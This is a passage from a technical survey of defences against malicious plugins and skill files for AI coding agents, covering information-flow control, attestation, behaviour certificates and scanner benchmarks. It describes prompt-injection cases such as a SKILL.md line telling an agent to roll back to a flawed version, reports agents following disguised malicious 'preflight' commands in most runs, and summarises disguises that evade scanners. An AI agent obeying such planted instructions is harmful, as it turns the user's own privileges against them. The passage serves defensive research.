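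Most importantly, germline execution protects only against disclosure. A malicious tool can still return false text or tell a permitted host to delete something.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after an incident with a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. A user gave it the name of the billing file in that folder as the place to save debugging output. The compiler overwrote the billing data, which the user had no right to change. No access rule had failed, because the compiler was allowed to write there.

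According to *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), outside content that steers a coding agent gains the developer's privileges. A skill's author can't log in to the user's mail or servers, but the agent can, and it treats the skill's SKILL.md file as guidance.

Suppose an attacker adds a sentence to the deployment assistant's SKILL.md telling the agent to restore version 1.4 of the user's service before each release "to establish a baseline". Version 1.4 has a serious security flaw. The agent calls the deployment server's normal tool at `deploy.example.com` with the user's token. A legitimate rollback needs the same access, so a sandbox that blocked the request would also break the plugin. AgentBound missed the clock server with the payment instruction for the same reason.

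Hardy's remedy was to have whoever names a file also supply the permission to use it. The compiler would then have tried to open the billing file with the user's authority and failed. This is hard to apply to an agent, because the client can't tell whether the user's request or a skill prompted a given command.

### How often agents comply

An agent could protect its user by refusing harmful instructions. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested two agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They took 471 Linux commands from a public library of simulated attacks and had six language models each describe every command as a routine development task, which produced 2,826 malicious skill files. Each file presented its command as a "mandatory preflight" step and also contained legitimate skills.

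The researchers asked each agent to read the project's files to learn what skills were available, then build a simple web app. The agents had 120 seconds and could act without approval.

| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Agent followed the malicious step | 95.5–96.1% | 71.6–74.0% |
| Same, for commands that send data out | 95.5% | 38.5% |
| Agent recognised the step as an attack | 17 runs | 95 runs |

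The two agents recognised the attack in only 1.99% of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the step or mentioned it without acting on it. Qwen Code also protected the user in 74 runs without noticing any danger, because it skipped the step as irrelevant to a web app.

"Followed" here means only that the agent said it would run the command, which was enough to count it as compromised, so the percentages measure willingness to comply rather than successful attacks. A separate check confirmed execution in only one of the 5,629 runs. Yang, Fu and colleagues attribute this to the 120-second limit and restrictions on the test environment. But they also say that 120 seconds was long enough in preliminary runs for the agents to run the command or decline it, which makes the time limit a less convincing explanation.

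The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than its narrow range suggests. Three small language models judged the transcripts, and their separate verdicts gave rates of 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%. One of the researchers then labelled a sample of the disputed runs without seeing the models' verdicts, which led to an estimate of 70.9%.

The study's claim that its rates are a lower bound on the risk is doubtful. Real attackers can use more elaborate disguises, but the study's task directed the agents to the skill file, and nobody had to approve the command. The tests covered one task, one disguise and two agents, one of which Google is retiring. A good sandbox would also have blocked many of the commands, such as those that changed system accounts. The results do show that these agents could not be relied on to refuse, so the protection has to come from outside the model.

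### Labels on what the agent reads

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the agent acts. Germline execution uses it to limit what a tool's code can send out. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, apply it to the agent's own decisions.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, which uses two language models. The first sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short Python program before anyone else's text can influence it. The second reads web pages, emails and other untrusted text but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. If an email contains an instruction to send a report to a different address, it can't add a step to the plan, and the policy can reject an address that came from the email.

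FIDES, described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, decides its next step as it goes along. It gives each piece of data one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. Text based on several sources is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If $S$ is the set of people who may read a message and $R$ the set of people who would receive it, FIDES can require that

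$$R \subseteq S$$

A separate rule allows an important action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it.

Ordinarily, an agent that had read one email from a stranger could do almost nothing afterwards under this rule. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that makes the decisions. If the user asks it to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, it works as follows:

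1. The main model calls the email tool. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable.
3. The main model sends that second variable to the colleague.

A hostile email can corrupt the summary, but it can't change the recipient or trigger another action, because the main model never reads it. When the next step depends on an email's content, such as whether it includes a meeting request, the second model can answer only yes or no, and a policy may allow the main model to act on that single bit.

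### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. With FIDES's policy checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks, all in the Slack tasks. The researchers reclassified those three after reading the transcripts, which brought their own count to zero.

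A plain agent with the same checks also stopped every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks. The hidden variables let FIDES recover some of them:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Unprotected agent | Plain agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
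| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES had a completion rate 8 percentage points higher than the plain agent with checks. A user deciding whether to turn on protection would care more about the 34-point drop from the unprotected agent.

Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, and current models would probably do better. But in more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right action depended on what the agent read. In one banking task, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do. A better model does not help there, because the policy forbids the action.

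CaMeL's performance penalty on the same benchmark appears to be lower. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as "comparatively modest" and likely to shrink as models become better at planning and writing code.

### When the untrusted text is the skill

Both systems still allow some leaks. FIDES controls the data that an agent sends, but an observer may learn something by seeing which tools the agent calls and in what order. Blocking these leaks would mean forbidding almost any outside action after the agent has read something private.

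The labels can also be wrong if a tool is dishonest. In CaMeL's interpreter, Aun and colleagues ran a tool that received a private email in one call and repeated it in the next. CaMeL labelled the second reply as public because that call had received no private data, and it allowed the agent to send the reply to a stranger. CaMeL's default policy would have blocked the attack, which worked only because the researchers had declared the tool free of side effects. Germline execution would give the reply the correct label, so it complements CaMeL well.

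Malicious skills are a more basic problem. Costa and colleagues assume that the agent's system messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy, but a plugin's publisher writes the skill descriptions that enter the model's prompt. If the client labels a skill as trusted, a malicious publisher can direct the agent. If it labels the skill as untrusted, the agent can't take any important action on the skill's instructions, so the deployment assistant can't deploy anything.

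FIDES's labels could support a compromise, because they can record who may have written a text. Let $W$ be the set of people whose text influenced a decision, and $W_a$ the set of people the user allows to influence action $a$. The client would permit the action only if

$$W \subseteq W_a$$

The user could then let the deployment assistant's publisher influence deployments but not email. The client would have to run each skill in a separate context, because otherwise the skill's label would spread to everything the agent did afterwards. Costa and colleagues describe such labels, but in their tests each source was either trusted or untrusted.

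Even this rule would allow the agent to restore version 1.4, because the user trusts the publisher to influence deployments. To block that instruction, someone would have to read it and know that version 1.4 has a security flaw.

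## What behavioural attestation means

Behavioural attestation would record that kind of judgement. An attestation is a signed statement by a named party about an identified piece of software or a running system, and a behavioural attestation concerns what a plugin does. Beyond that, the term has no settled meaning. *Your AI Agent's Plugins Could Be Malware. Nobody's Checking*, a commentary on Koi's audit of ClawHub, tells readers to press vendors for "Sandboxing. Code signing. Behavioral attestation." but never defines the last. HUMMBL's *MCP Attestation*, a design preview, uses "attestation" for access tokens, lists of approved servers and receipts. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) uses it for a check that decides whether an agent may connect to an MCP server and which of the server's tools the agent may use.

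### Three meanings

The term covers at least three different things. A test report is a tester's signed record of how one exact version of a plugin behaved in stated tests. A behaviour certificate is a signed list of what a plugin may do, which the client enforces. In remote attestation, a running system proves to a distant party which software it is running, or what that software has done. For the deployment assistant, they might look like this:

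```
Test report
  plugin:     deploy-service 1.5, digest 9f2c...
  conditions: 200 release requests, named model and client
  observed:   read the project folder, contacted deploy.example.com
  signed by:  an independent tester

Behaviour certificate
  plugin:     deploy-service 1.5, digest 9f2c...
  permitted:  read the project folder, contact deploy.example.com
  signed by:  the publisher or a reviewer

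Remote attestation
  machine:    deploy.example.com
  running:    server program, digest 41ab...
  challenge:  random number 7731, sent by the client a moment ago
  signed by:  a key inside the machine's processor
```

| | Test report | Behaviour certificate | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a user may conclude | this version behaved this way in these tests | the client will block anything outside the list | that machine was running that program at that moment |
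| What a liar could still do | write a plugin that behaves well only during tests, or bribe the tester | do harm with permitted actions, or request too many of them | run a harmful program and truthfully prove it |

Neither a code signature nor a scanner's verdict describes what a plugin does. The verdict becomes an attestation if the scanner's operator signs it together with the plugin's digest, but the attestation is behavioural only if the scanner ran the plugin and recorded what happened. An activity log records what a plugin did on one user's computer. It may reveal a theft afterwards, but it can't guarantee how the plugin will behave in the next session, and anyone who controls the computer can edit an ordinary log.

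### Older ideas

In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which the publisher attaches a formal proof that a program obeys a safety rule, such as never touching memory outside its own area. The user's computer checks the proof before running the program. A proof that passes shows that the program obeys the rule for every possible input, so the user doesn't have to trust the publisher. But proofs are hard to write, and someone first has to express the rule mathematically. Nobody can yet express such a rule for a language model's response to a SKILL.md file, so the method suits a plugin's code better than its instructions.

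In remote attestation, as Bravi, Ferro and colleagues describe it, a machine reports measurements of its software and configuration, and an outside party compares them with the values it expects. These measurements are usually digests. In 2004 Vivek Haldar, Deepak Chandra and Michael Franz objected that a digest identifies a program without describing its behaviour. They proposed semantic remote attestation, in which a trusted virtual machine checks properties of the program it is running and reports those instead.

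RFC 9334, published by the IETF in 2023, sets out a common architecture for attestation. The machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier evaluates the evidence, and the party that relies on the machine decides what to allow. That party can therefore act on the verifier's result without understanding every processor's evidence format.

### A2AS behaviour certificates

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov et al., 2025) proposes five controls for AI agents, including a behaviour certificate. The certificate lists the agent's tools and the files, commands and other resources it may use. The developer can supply the certificate, or a company can inspect the agent and sign its own. When the agent calls a tool, A2AS code outside the model compares the call with the certificate. A company could use this to make certain files read-only or to permit only approved commands. Most of the other controls add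 tags and instructions to the prompt, so they depend on the model obeying them. The paper reports no tests of any of the five controls.

A certificate only describes an agent's behaviour unless something enforces it. On 26 January 2026, A2AS (2026) proposed adding a certificate to DiffGraph-CLI, a tool that analyses code changes with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The proposal added a 273-line file without changing the tool's code, prompts or configuration. A2AS listed the project as certified before its maintainers had accepted the file. An automated reviewer reported that four entries gave the wrong path for a module and that several settings contained "False" where the format expects "false". These errors do little harm in a description, but they could cause a client that compares text exactly to block a permitted command. A2AS also expects someone to update the file whenever the agent changes.

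Neelou and Novikov are affiliated with Wallarm, a security company that sells a product based on these certificates. According to Wallarm's *Behavior Cert*, the product drafts a certificate from an agent's observed behaviour, waits for a person to review and sign it, and then reports anything the agent does that the certificate doesn't cover. A separate feature can turn a report into a proposed blocking rule. Drafting from observed behaviour saves work, but it has the same weakness as AgentBound's generated manifests. If the agent is already sending data to an attacker, the draft may list the attacker's address as a normal destination.

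*a2as implementation poc*, a small demonstration, enforces its certificate by passing each of the agent's actions through a proxy. Its sample certificate lets the agent read and write in one folder and fetch data from GitHub.

### Capability-bound certificates

An agent can also gain new tools after someone has approved it. Suppose a company certifies an agent to write and test code, and the agent later installs a web browser plugin. Its ordinary credentials remain valid because they identify the agent but don't list its tools.

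Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that names the agent's model and every tool it has. For each tool $i$, the certificate covers the name $s_i$, version $v_i$, digest $h_i$ and permissions $P_i$. The issuer puts the list into a fixed form and computes

$$H_{\text{cert}} = \text{SHA-256}(\{(s_1, v_1, h_1, P_1), \dots, (s_n, v_n, h_n, P_n)\})$$

When the agent requests access to something at time $t$, a verifier does four checks:

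1. It follows the chain of certificates to a root it trusts.
2. It computes $H(t)$ from the agent's current tools in the same way, and refuses access unless $H(t) = H_{\text{cert}}$.
3. It checks that the request is within the agent's limits.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

Adding, removing or updating a tool changes $H(t)$, so someone has to approve a new certificate. The agent's conversations and saved memories don't affect $H(t)$.

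If a tool's source code is public, $h_i$ is a digest of the code. For a closed-source tool, $h_i$ covers only the public description, which leaves the same gap as the signed tool definitions in MCPS. The second check also needs an accurate list of the agent's current tools. An attacker who controls the program that supplies the list can submit the old list.

Zhou built a toolkit and tested it on five cooperating agents that made real calls to Claude. The checks and record-keeping added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds. The toolkit detected all seven attacks Zhou staged, including one in which an agent certified for Claude Sonnet 4 used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. Zhou checked nine more attacks with unit tests, but says these tests show only that the algorithms are correct, not that they would withstand real attackers.

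### ACLE-MCP's attested leases

A client can't compute the digest of a program on someone else's machine, so remote MCP servers need remote attestation. A login token shows that the client may use the server, but not which program will handle its request. An intruder may have replaced the program since the last check, or the operator may have gone back to a version with a known flaw.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACLE-MCP*, tie the permission for each sensitive call to a recent check of the machine. If an agent asks a remote server to release version 1.5 of a service, the system works as follows:

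1. The client sets the limits of the call, including the tool, the operation, the service it may change and any other systems the server may contact.
2. A verifier obtains fresh evidence about the program that will handle the call. If the program is acceptable, the verifier signs a result with an expiry time.
3. An issuer combines this result with the user's login and the client's limits in a lease, a short-lived permission that only this client can use.
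4. A gate in front of the server checks the login, the lease, the age of the verifier's result and the details of the request. It passes the request on only if everything matches.
5. For high-impact operations, the server also returns a signed receipt that links the lease to the request and its result.

The system blocked all 190 attacks in one set of tests, but let 30 through without the machine check. In a separate test with AI agents, a simpler system that checked only the limits and order of calls blocked five of the six kinds of attack, so the limits account for much of the protection.

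A check of the machine is useful only for a very short time. When the gate accepted results up to 50 milliseconds old, it stopped every simulated attack that exploited the gap between the check and the call. At 500 milliseconds it stopped 60%, and at five seconds it stopped none. The exact percentages depend on the timing of the attacks, but the decline shows why a single check at the start of a session is not enough.

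With the full system, 95% of normal requests took at most 15.34 milliseconds, compared with 12.20 for a login check alone. Those tests ran on a local machine with simulated logins and hardware evidence. The researchers also connected the system to a real login server and a virtual security chip, which confirmed that the parts work together but didn't measure how much they would slow requests on production hardware.

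Leases protect users from intruders and mistakes much better than from a dishonest operator, because the operator decides which programs are acceptable and controls the gate. If postmark-mcp had been a remote server, its publisher could have approved version 1.0.16 and obtained valid leases for it. Ding and colleagues say that the system does not prove what a tool's code does, and that its guarantee fails for any route around the gate.

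Two smaller projects attest different parts of the connection. When a client connects, *attestable-mcp-server* proves that it is running the same code that GitHub's build service produced. Users can rebuild the code and compare the measurements themselves. *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* attests a gateway that checks each tool call against a set of rules. The tool server stays outside the protected hardware, so the attestation shows that the gateway is enforcing its rules but shows nothing about the tool.

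### Skills with verification levels

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, also by Metere, proposes recording in each skill's signed manifest how thoroughly someone has verified it. The level determines when the agent must ask a person before doing something irreversible, such as sending an email or making a payment:

| Level | Basis | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | none | a person approves each one |
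| Declared | an authorised signer examined the skill | those the skill declared need no approval |
| Tested | the skill also passed a test run | the same, but a mismatch in the records stops the session |
| Formal | a machine-checked proof | the same as for tested |

The operator sets the level before the session starts, and the agent can't raise it. Any change to the skill cancels its tested status. Metere is inconsistent about actions that a skill didn't declare. In one passage the system refuses them, and in another it asks a person.

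In the test run, several AI agents urge destructive changes to a set of files. Let $D$ be the set of changes that actually happened and $S$ the set logged as approved and carried out, with each change written as an operation and a target. The skill passes if $D = S$ after every round.

This test checks the approval system and its log more than the skill. A skill passes if it deletes a file with the system's approval and the deletion is logged correctly. It also passes if it writes false content to an approved file, or if it only reads data and leaks it. Metere acknowledges the last two gaps. In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. But the faults were in the approval system, such as an action that bypassed it, and none of the runs tested published skills. A user could therefore wrongly take "tested" to mean that a skill is harmless.

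### What exists and what is still on paper

| Proposal | Built | Measured | Not yet done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2AS certificates | a file format, a commercial monitor, a small demonstration | nothing in the original paper | a widely accepted standard |
| Capability-bound certificates | a toolkit | delay and staged attacks | hardware proof of an agent's identity |
| ACLE-MCP leases | a prototype | delay and staged attacks, mainly with simulated evidence | production hardware |
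| Verification levels | an agent runtime with an approval system | faults planted in the approval system | formal proofs for skills |

Standards work is at an earlier stage. The Internet-Draft *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adding an agent's capabilities and trust level to an ordinary certificate. Another Internet-Draft, IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), covers where an agent comes from and explicitly excludes its behaviour.

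### Code that waits for a trigger

Suppose the deployment assistant's `check_health.sh` works normally until it finds a project named "payroll", then sends the deployment token to an attacker. A tester who never uses that name won't see the theft, so their signed report will be honest but will omit it.

More tests help, but only slowly. If a plugin passes $n$ independent tests, Zhou's formula gives 99% confidence that it misbehaves on no more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of similar requests, where

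$$\epsilon = 1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

After 100 tests this limit is 4.5%, and after 500 it is 0.9%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 4.6 million tests. Even then, the formula applies only to requests like those in the tests, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it at any time.

Zhou also tested language models altered to contain hidden triggers and detected about 99% of them, because the alterations had changed the models' ordinary answers too. That result doesn't apply to plugin code, where one added condition can leave every ordinary result unchanged.

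A behaviour certificate works better here, because the client enforces it whether or not the trigger has fired. It would stop the script from contacting an unlisted host, but not from misusing `deploy.example.com`. Remote attestation would confirm that the program, including the trigger, hadn't changed.

### A plugin that depends on the model

The same SKILL.md can have different effects with different models. In the tests by Yang, Fu and colleagues, Gemini CLI agreed to follow malicious skill files far more often than Qwen Code did. A test report therefore has to name the model and client as well as the plugin's digest, and it should lapse when the model or client changes. The provider may change the model without telling anyone.

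Even one model may not behave the same way twice. Zhou repeatedly sent the same prompts to nine models, with settings meant to minimise randomness, and scored how closely each model's answers matched. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.987 out of 1 and Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.169. Answers with different wording may still lead to the same actions, but a single successful test is weaker evidence of how a less consistent model will behave.

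When the client enforces a certificate outside the model, the same limits apply whichever model reads the skill, but behaviour within those limits still depends on the model. One model may ignore the instruction to restore version 1.4, while another carries it out using permitted calls.

### Two harmless plugins together

Suppose one plugin summarises a company's private incident notes and another posts updates to its public status page. A tester examines each separately and finds that it works as described. However, an agent with both plugins may summarise the notes and post the summary publicly. This is an example of the composition problem, in which two components that each obey their own rules can still break a rule when used together.

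*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the same difficulty for AI agents in companies, where a series of authorised steps can produce an outcome that nobody approved. Testing every combination is impractical, because an agent with 20 plugins has more than a million combinations of two or more.

Zhou's certificates help a little, because adding the second plugin changes $H(t)$, so someone must approve the new set. But that person still has to notice the danger, and Zhou's system does not control what data passes between tools. ACLE-MCP can limit which other systems a server contacts, but here the agent carries the text from one plugin to the other. Information-flow control suits this case better, because a label on the private notes carries over to the summary and can stop the agent from posting it.

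### What attestation costs

Remote attestation needs processors that can measure and protect running code, such as those with Intel's SGX or TDX. Zhou notes that most companies offering language models over the internet don't provide such attestation. The evidence also needs frequent renewal. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, includes a policy for how often to renew it.

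Without special hardware, a verifier can check that an agent used the declared model by rerunning the request on that model and comparing the answers. This takes at least as much computing as the original request, so checking every answer would at least double the total computing required.

Test reports require a lot of repeated work. If a marketplace ran 100 tests of each skill on each combination of three models and two clients, every new version would need 600 runs. Testing one version of each of the 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 would take about 29 million runs. Someone would also have to write suitable tests and investigate the failures.

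Every update must be examined and certified again. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls the overhead negligible because each operation takes less than 100 microseconds. This estimate leaves out the time a reviewer would need to examine 520 updates. Zhou suggests issuing fewer new certificates by approving a range of versions in advance, but this would also approve updates that nobody has examined. For example, a certificate that accepted any 1.0 release of postmark-mcp would have accepted version 1.0.16.

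## How reliably a plugin's behaviour can be checked

A signed test report can be no more reliable than the test it records. Testers can search a plugin's files for suspicious patterns, have a language model read the files, or run the plugin and record what it does. The detection rate (the share of malicious plugins flagged) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless plugins flagged) measure how well each method works. Either rate is easy to improve at the expense of the other, since a scanner that flags every plugin has a detection rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. The tests described here all cover skills, so they provide little evidence about MCP servers.

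### Searching for patterns

A pattern scanner checks files against a list of rules, such as one that matches any command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. More advanced scanners also trace data through the code, from a source such as a password file to a destination such as a web request. These scanners cost little to run, usually take a few seconds, and always give the same result for the same files.

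Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub-Mod is their name for ClawHub's own rule-based scanner, and Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4 are the language models that some detectors used:

| Detector | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod, patterns | 7.4% | 0% | 0.05 s |
| SkillSpector, patterns only | 52.0% | 17.3% | 1 s |
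| skillscan-security, patterns | 85.1% | 50.4% | 25 s |
| SkillSpector, patterns and GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 21 s |
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 78 s |
| skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | 70 s |

Pattern scanners do worst when the attack is written in plain language. One malicious ClawHub skill used the same kind of "Prerequisites" section as ClawHavoc, and the section contained no command for a rule to match. SkillSpector's patterns caught 11.8% of a set of skills whose attacks were mostly written as instructions. Broader rules catch more attacks but also flag more harmless code. For example, skillscan-security flagged an ordinary JavaScript function declaration as a sign of hidden code.

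A scanner's score also depends heavily on which attacks are in the test. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines. It caught 87.9% of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, but only 21.6% of a larger set of 3,944 that included thousands of attacks the researchers had generated and tested in a sandbox. Most of the ClawHub skills told the user or agent to install malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of these but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials directly. It flagged just 4 of 4,000 harmless skills, so a warning from it deserves attention, but a clean result mainly rules out familiar kinds of malware.

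### Having a language model read the files

A language model can judge whether an action fits a skill's purpose, for example whether a skill is sending an API key to the service that issued it, which is an ordinary login, or to a stranger, which is theft. Models don't always make this distinction. The clawcall skill, which makes phone calls for the user, triggered a false alarm because it sent its key to the ClawCall service. Of the findings behind false alarms that Yang, Ying and colleagues examined, 36% involved access to credentials, settings and other local data.

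In 64% to 90% of the malicious skills they missed, depending on the detector, detectors that used a model had identified the attack but rated it too low or dismissed it. In 92 cases, skill-vetter classed malicious instructions as harmless because the skill's folder contained no code to carry them out, even though some of the instructions told the user to run a script from elsewhere. Better prompts can correct some of these mistakes. After the researchers revised skill-vetter's prompt, its false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from about 66 to 9 on one set of 150 harmless skills, and it also missed fewer malicious ones.

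Verdicts can also change from one run to the next. The researchers ran each detector three times with the same model and settings. On one set of real skills, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict for 64.3% of them and SkillSpector for 57.4%. Average accuracy varied much less, so it doesn't show how often individual verdicts change. A skill may therefore get a signed pass by chance, and a publisher could resubmit the same skill until it passes. A marketplace can run the detector several times and block any skill that fails once, but this costs more and raises more false alarms.

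Reading one skill once cost between $0.0004 and $0.55, depending on the detector and model, or between $20 and about $28,000 for 50,000 skills.

### SkillGate

SkillGate, the tool that Yang, Fu and colleagues built, uses patterns to decide what a model should read. It intercepts a skill before installation and works as follows:

1. It compares the skill's text with 530 patterns, most of them based on a public catalogue of attack techniques.
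2. If nothing matches, it lets the skill through without using a model.
3. If something matches, it sends the surrounding text to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. It takes 500 characters on each side of a match and sends at most 8,000 characters in total.
4. It then installs, quarantines or blocks the skill, or issues a warning, depending on the model's verdict and confidence.

In a test on 1,500 real harmless skills and 150 handmade malicious ones, SkillGate caught 76.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones, about 17. The patterns alone had flagged 406 harmless skills, so the model removed nearly all the false alarms. Two-thirds of the skills never reached the model. The average check took 0.8 seconds and sent the model about 420 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. That was 77% fewer than sending every file in full.

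The savings reduce detection because the patterns missed 15 of the malicious skills, so the model never read them, and because excerpts can leave out important context. The same model caught 80.4% of the malicious skills when it read every file in full, though with more false alarms. SkillGate's installation check also reads only a package's Markdown files, so it would not examine a malicious Python script. The test assumed that attackers hadn't studied the patterns, although the patterns are public.

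### Behavioral Integrity Verification

Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV) checks whether a skill does what its description says. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, divide what a skill can do into 29 capabilities, such as reading sensitive files or making web requests. For a skill $s$, let $D(s)$ be the capabilities it declares and $A(s)$ those that appear in its code and instructions. The tool then computes two differences:

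$$U(s) = A(s) \setminus D(s), \qquad O(s) = D(s) \setminus A(s)$$

$U(s)$ contains undeclared capabilities and $O(s)$ contains declared ones that the skill never uses. If the deployment assistant declares only that it reads project files and contacts a server, but `check_health.sh` also opens the user's SSH keys, then $U(s)$ includes reading sensitive files.

BIV uses ordinary programs to extract capabilities from a skill's manifest and code, and a language model to extract them from its written text. The model must quote the passage that supports each capability it reports, and BIV discards the claim if the quotation doesn't appear in the skill.

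Wu and colleagues ran BIV on 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry in early 2026 and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. BIV classified 163,754 of the mismatches by cause and attributed 81.1% to oversight, including about 8,000 unclear cases, and 18.9% to hostile intent. A mismatch alone is therefore weak evidence of malice, and a marketplace that rejected every inaccurate declaration would mostly reject honest publishers.

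Two people checked a sample of 150 mismatches. Where both could reach a conclusion, the evidence supported the claimed capability in 88% to 98% of cases. They did not check the intent labels, so the 18.9% is the tool's own estimate. The tool's figure of 8.8% for malicious skills is also an estimate, and nobody confirmed it by running the skills.

To detect malicious skills, BIV gives its evidence and the skill to Claude Opus 4.6. A fixed rule overrides a "safe" verdict if the evidence reaches a set level of risk. In one test, a skill for editing presentations contained a hidden line that tried every 30 seconds to give an outsider control of the computer. The model rated the skill safe, but the rule blocked it.

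On a benchmark of 906 skills, BIV caught 92.8% of the malicious ones with a false alarm rate of 2.2%. But 360 of the 404 malicious skills were synthetic, and BIV caught only 28 of the 44 real ones. That was still twice as many as the same model caught without BIV's evidence. BIV doesn't record where a skill sends data, so a request to the skill's own service looks the same as a request to an attacker's server. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can also miss hidden code, because it never runs the skill.

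### Running the skill and recording what it does

Dynamic analysis runs a plugin in a sandbox and records what it does. Malicious code can look harmless, but to steal a key it has to open the file containing the key and send the key somewhere. Both actions require system calls, which a monitor outside the plugin can record.

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, describe SkillDetonate, a tool of this kind from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. If `check_health.sh` secretly stole SSH keys, a test would proceed like this:

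1. SkillDetonate starts an ordinary coding agent in a container and has it use the skill.
2. The script tries to read the SSH key. The file system returns a unique marker in place of a real key.
3. The script encodes the marker and saves the result in another file. A monitor in the Linux kernel records which process read the marker and which files that process wrote, so it can follow the data without decoding it.
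4. The script sends the second file to a host that is not on the approved list.
5. SkillDetonate reports the skill as malicious.

The tool also reports a skill that writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. If the skill creates new instructions while running, SkillDetonate gives those to the agent too. The tool must track where data goes because many harmless skills both read a sensitive file and use the network. When the researchers turned this tracking off, the false alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%.

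### Disguised skills

The researchers built SkillDetonate after testing eight scanners on disguised skills. They took 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub and changed their appearance but not their behaviour. One kind of disguise got past every scanner more than 90% of the time, and a lighter one got past most pattern scanners more than 80% of the time. These rates appear to measure how many warnings disappeared rather than how many skills passed, since one scanner had issued 22,377 warnings beforehand, far more than the number of skills. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* adds that every skill in the sample had already triggered a warning from some detector. The sample therefore contained no attacks that all the detectors had missed.

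Ji and colleagues then compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner on smaller sets of skills whose behaviour they could reproduce. The rows for disguised skills give the results for the lighter disguise first:

| | Cisco's scanner | SkillDetonate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks caught, no disguise | 64.0% | 98.0% |
| Synthetic attacks caught, disguised | 5.3%, 24.0% | 96.7%, 95.3% |
| Real malicious skills caught, no disguise | 98.6% | 87.6% |
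| Real malicious skills caught, disguised | 10.1%, 9.6% | 83.8%, 90.5% |
| Harmless skills flagged | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| Time per skill | 21 s | 153 s |

On average, SkillDetonate caught 97% of the synthetic attacks and 87% of the real ones. Cisco's scanner was better and faster on undisguised real skills, so it still makes sense to run a scanner first. SkillDetonate takes 153 seconds per skill, so testing 50,000 skills would take one machine about 89 days, or 100 machines less than a day.

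The 87% leaves out 81 of the 703 real skills, because the researchers couldn't reproduce the attacks in a single Linux sandbox. A marketplace that let those 81 through untested would catch about 78% of the undisguised skills. The 2% is uncertain, because it comes from three false alarms in 150 tests, all on skills from the synthetic benchmark.

*SkillSentry* (2026) compares what happens with the skill switched on and off. If an effect disappears when the skill is off, the skill probably caused it. SkillSentry then checks whether the advertised task requires that effect. On one benchmark, it caught 96.1% of harmful skills with a false alarm rate of 4.2%. Cisco's scanner, using a language model, caught 97.0% but flagged 53.7% of the harmless skills. With other models and skills, Guo and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of about 37% for Cisco's scanner, and Yang, Ying and colleagues measured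 about 17%. A false alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless skills tested.

### What a test run can miss

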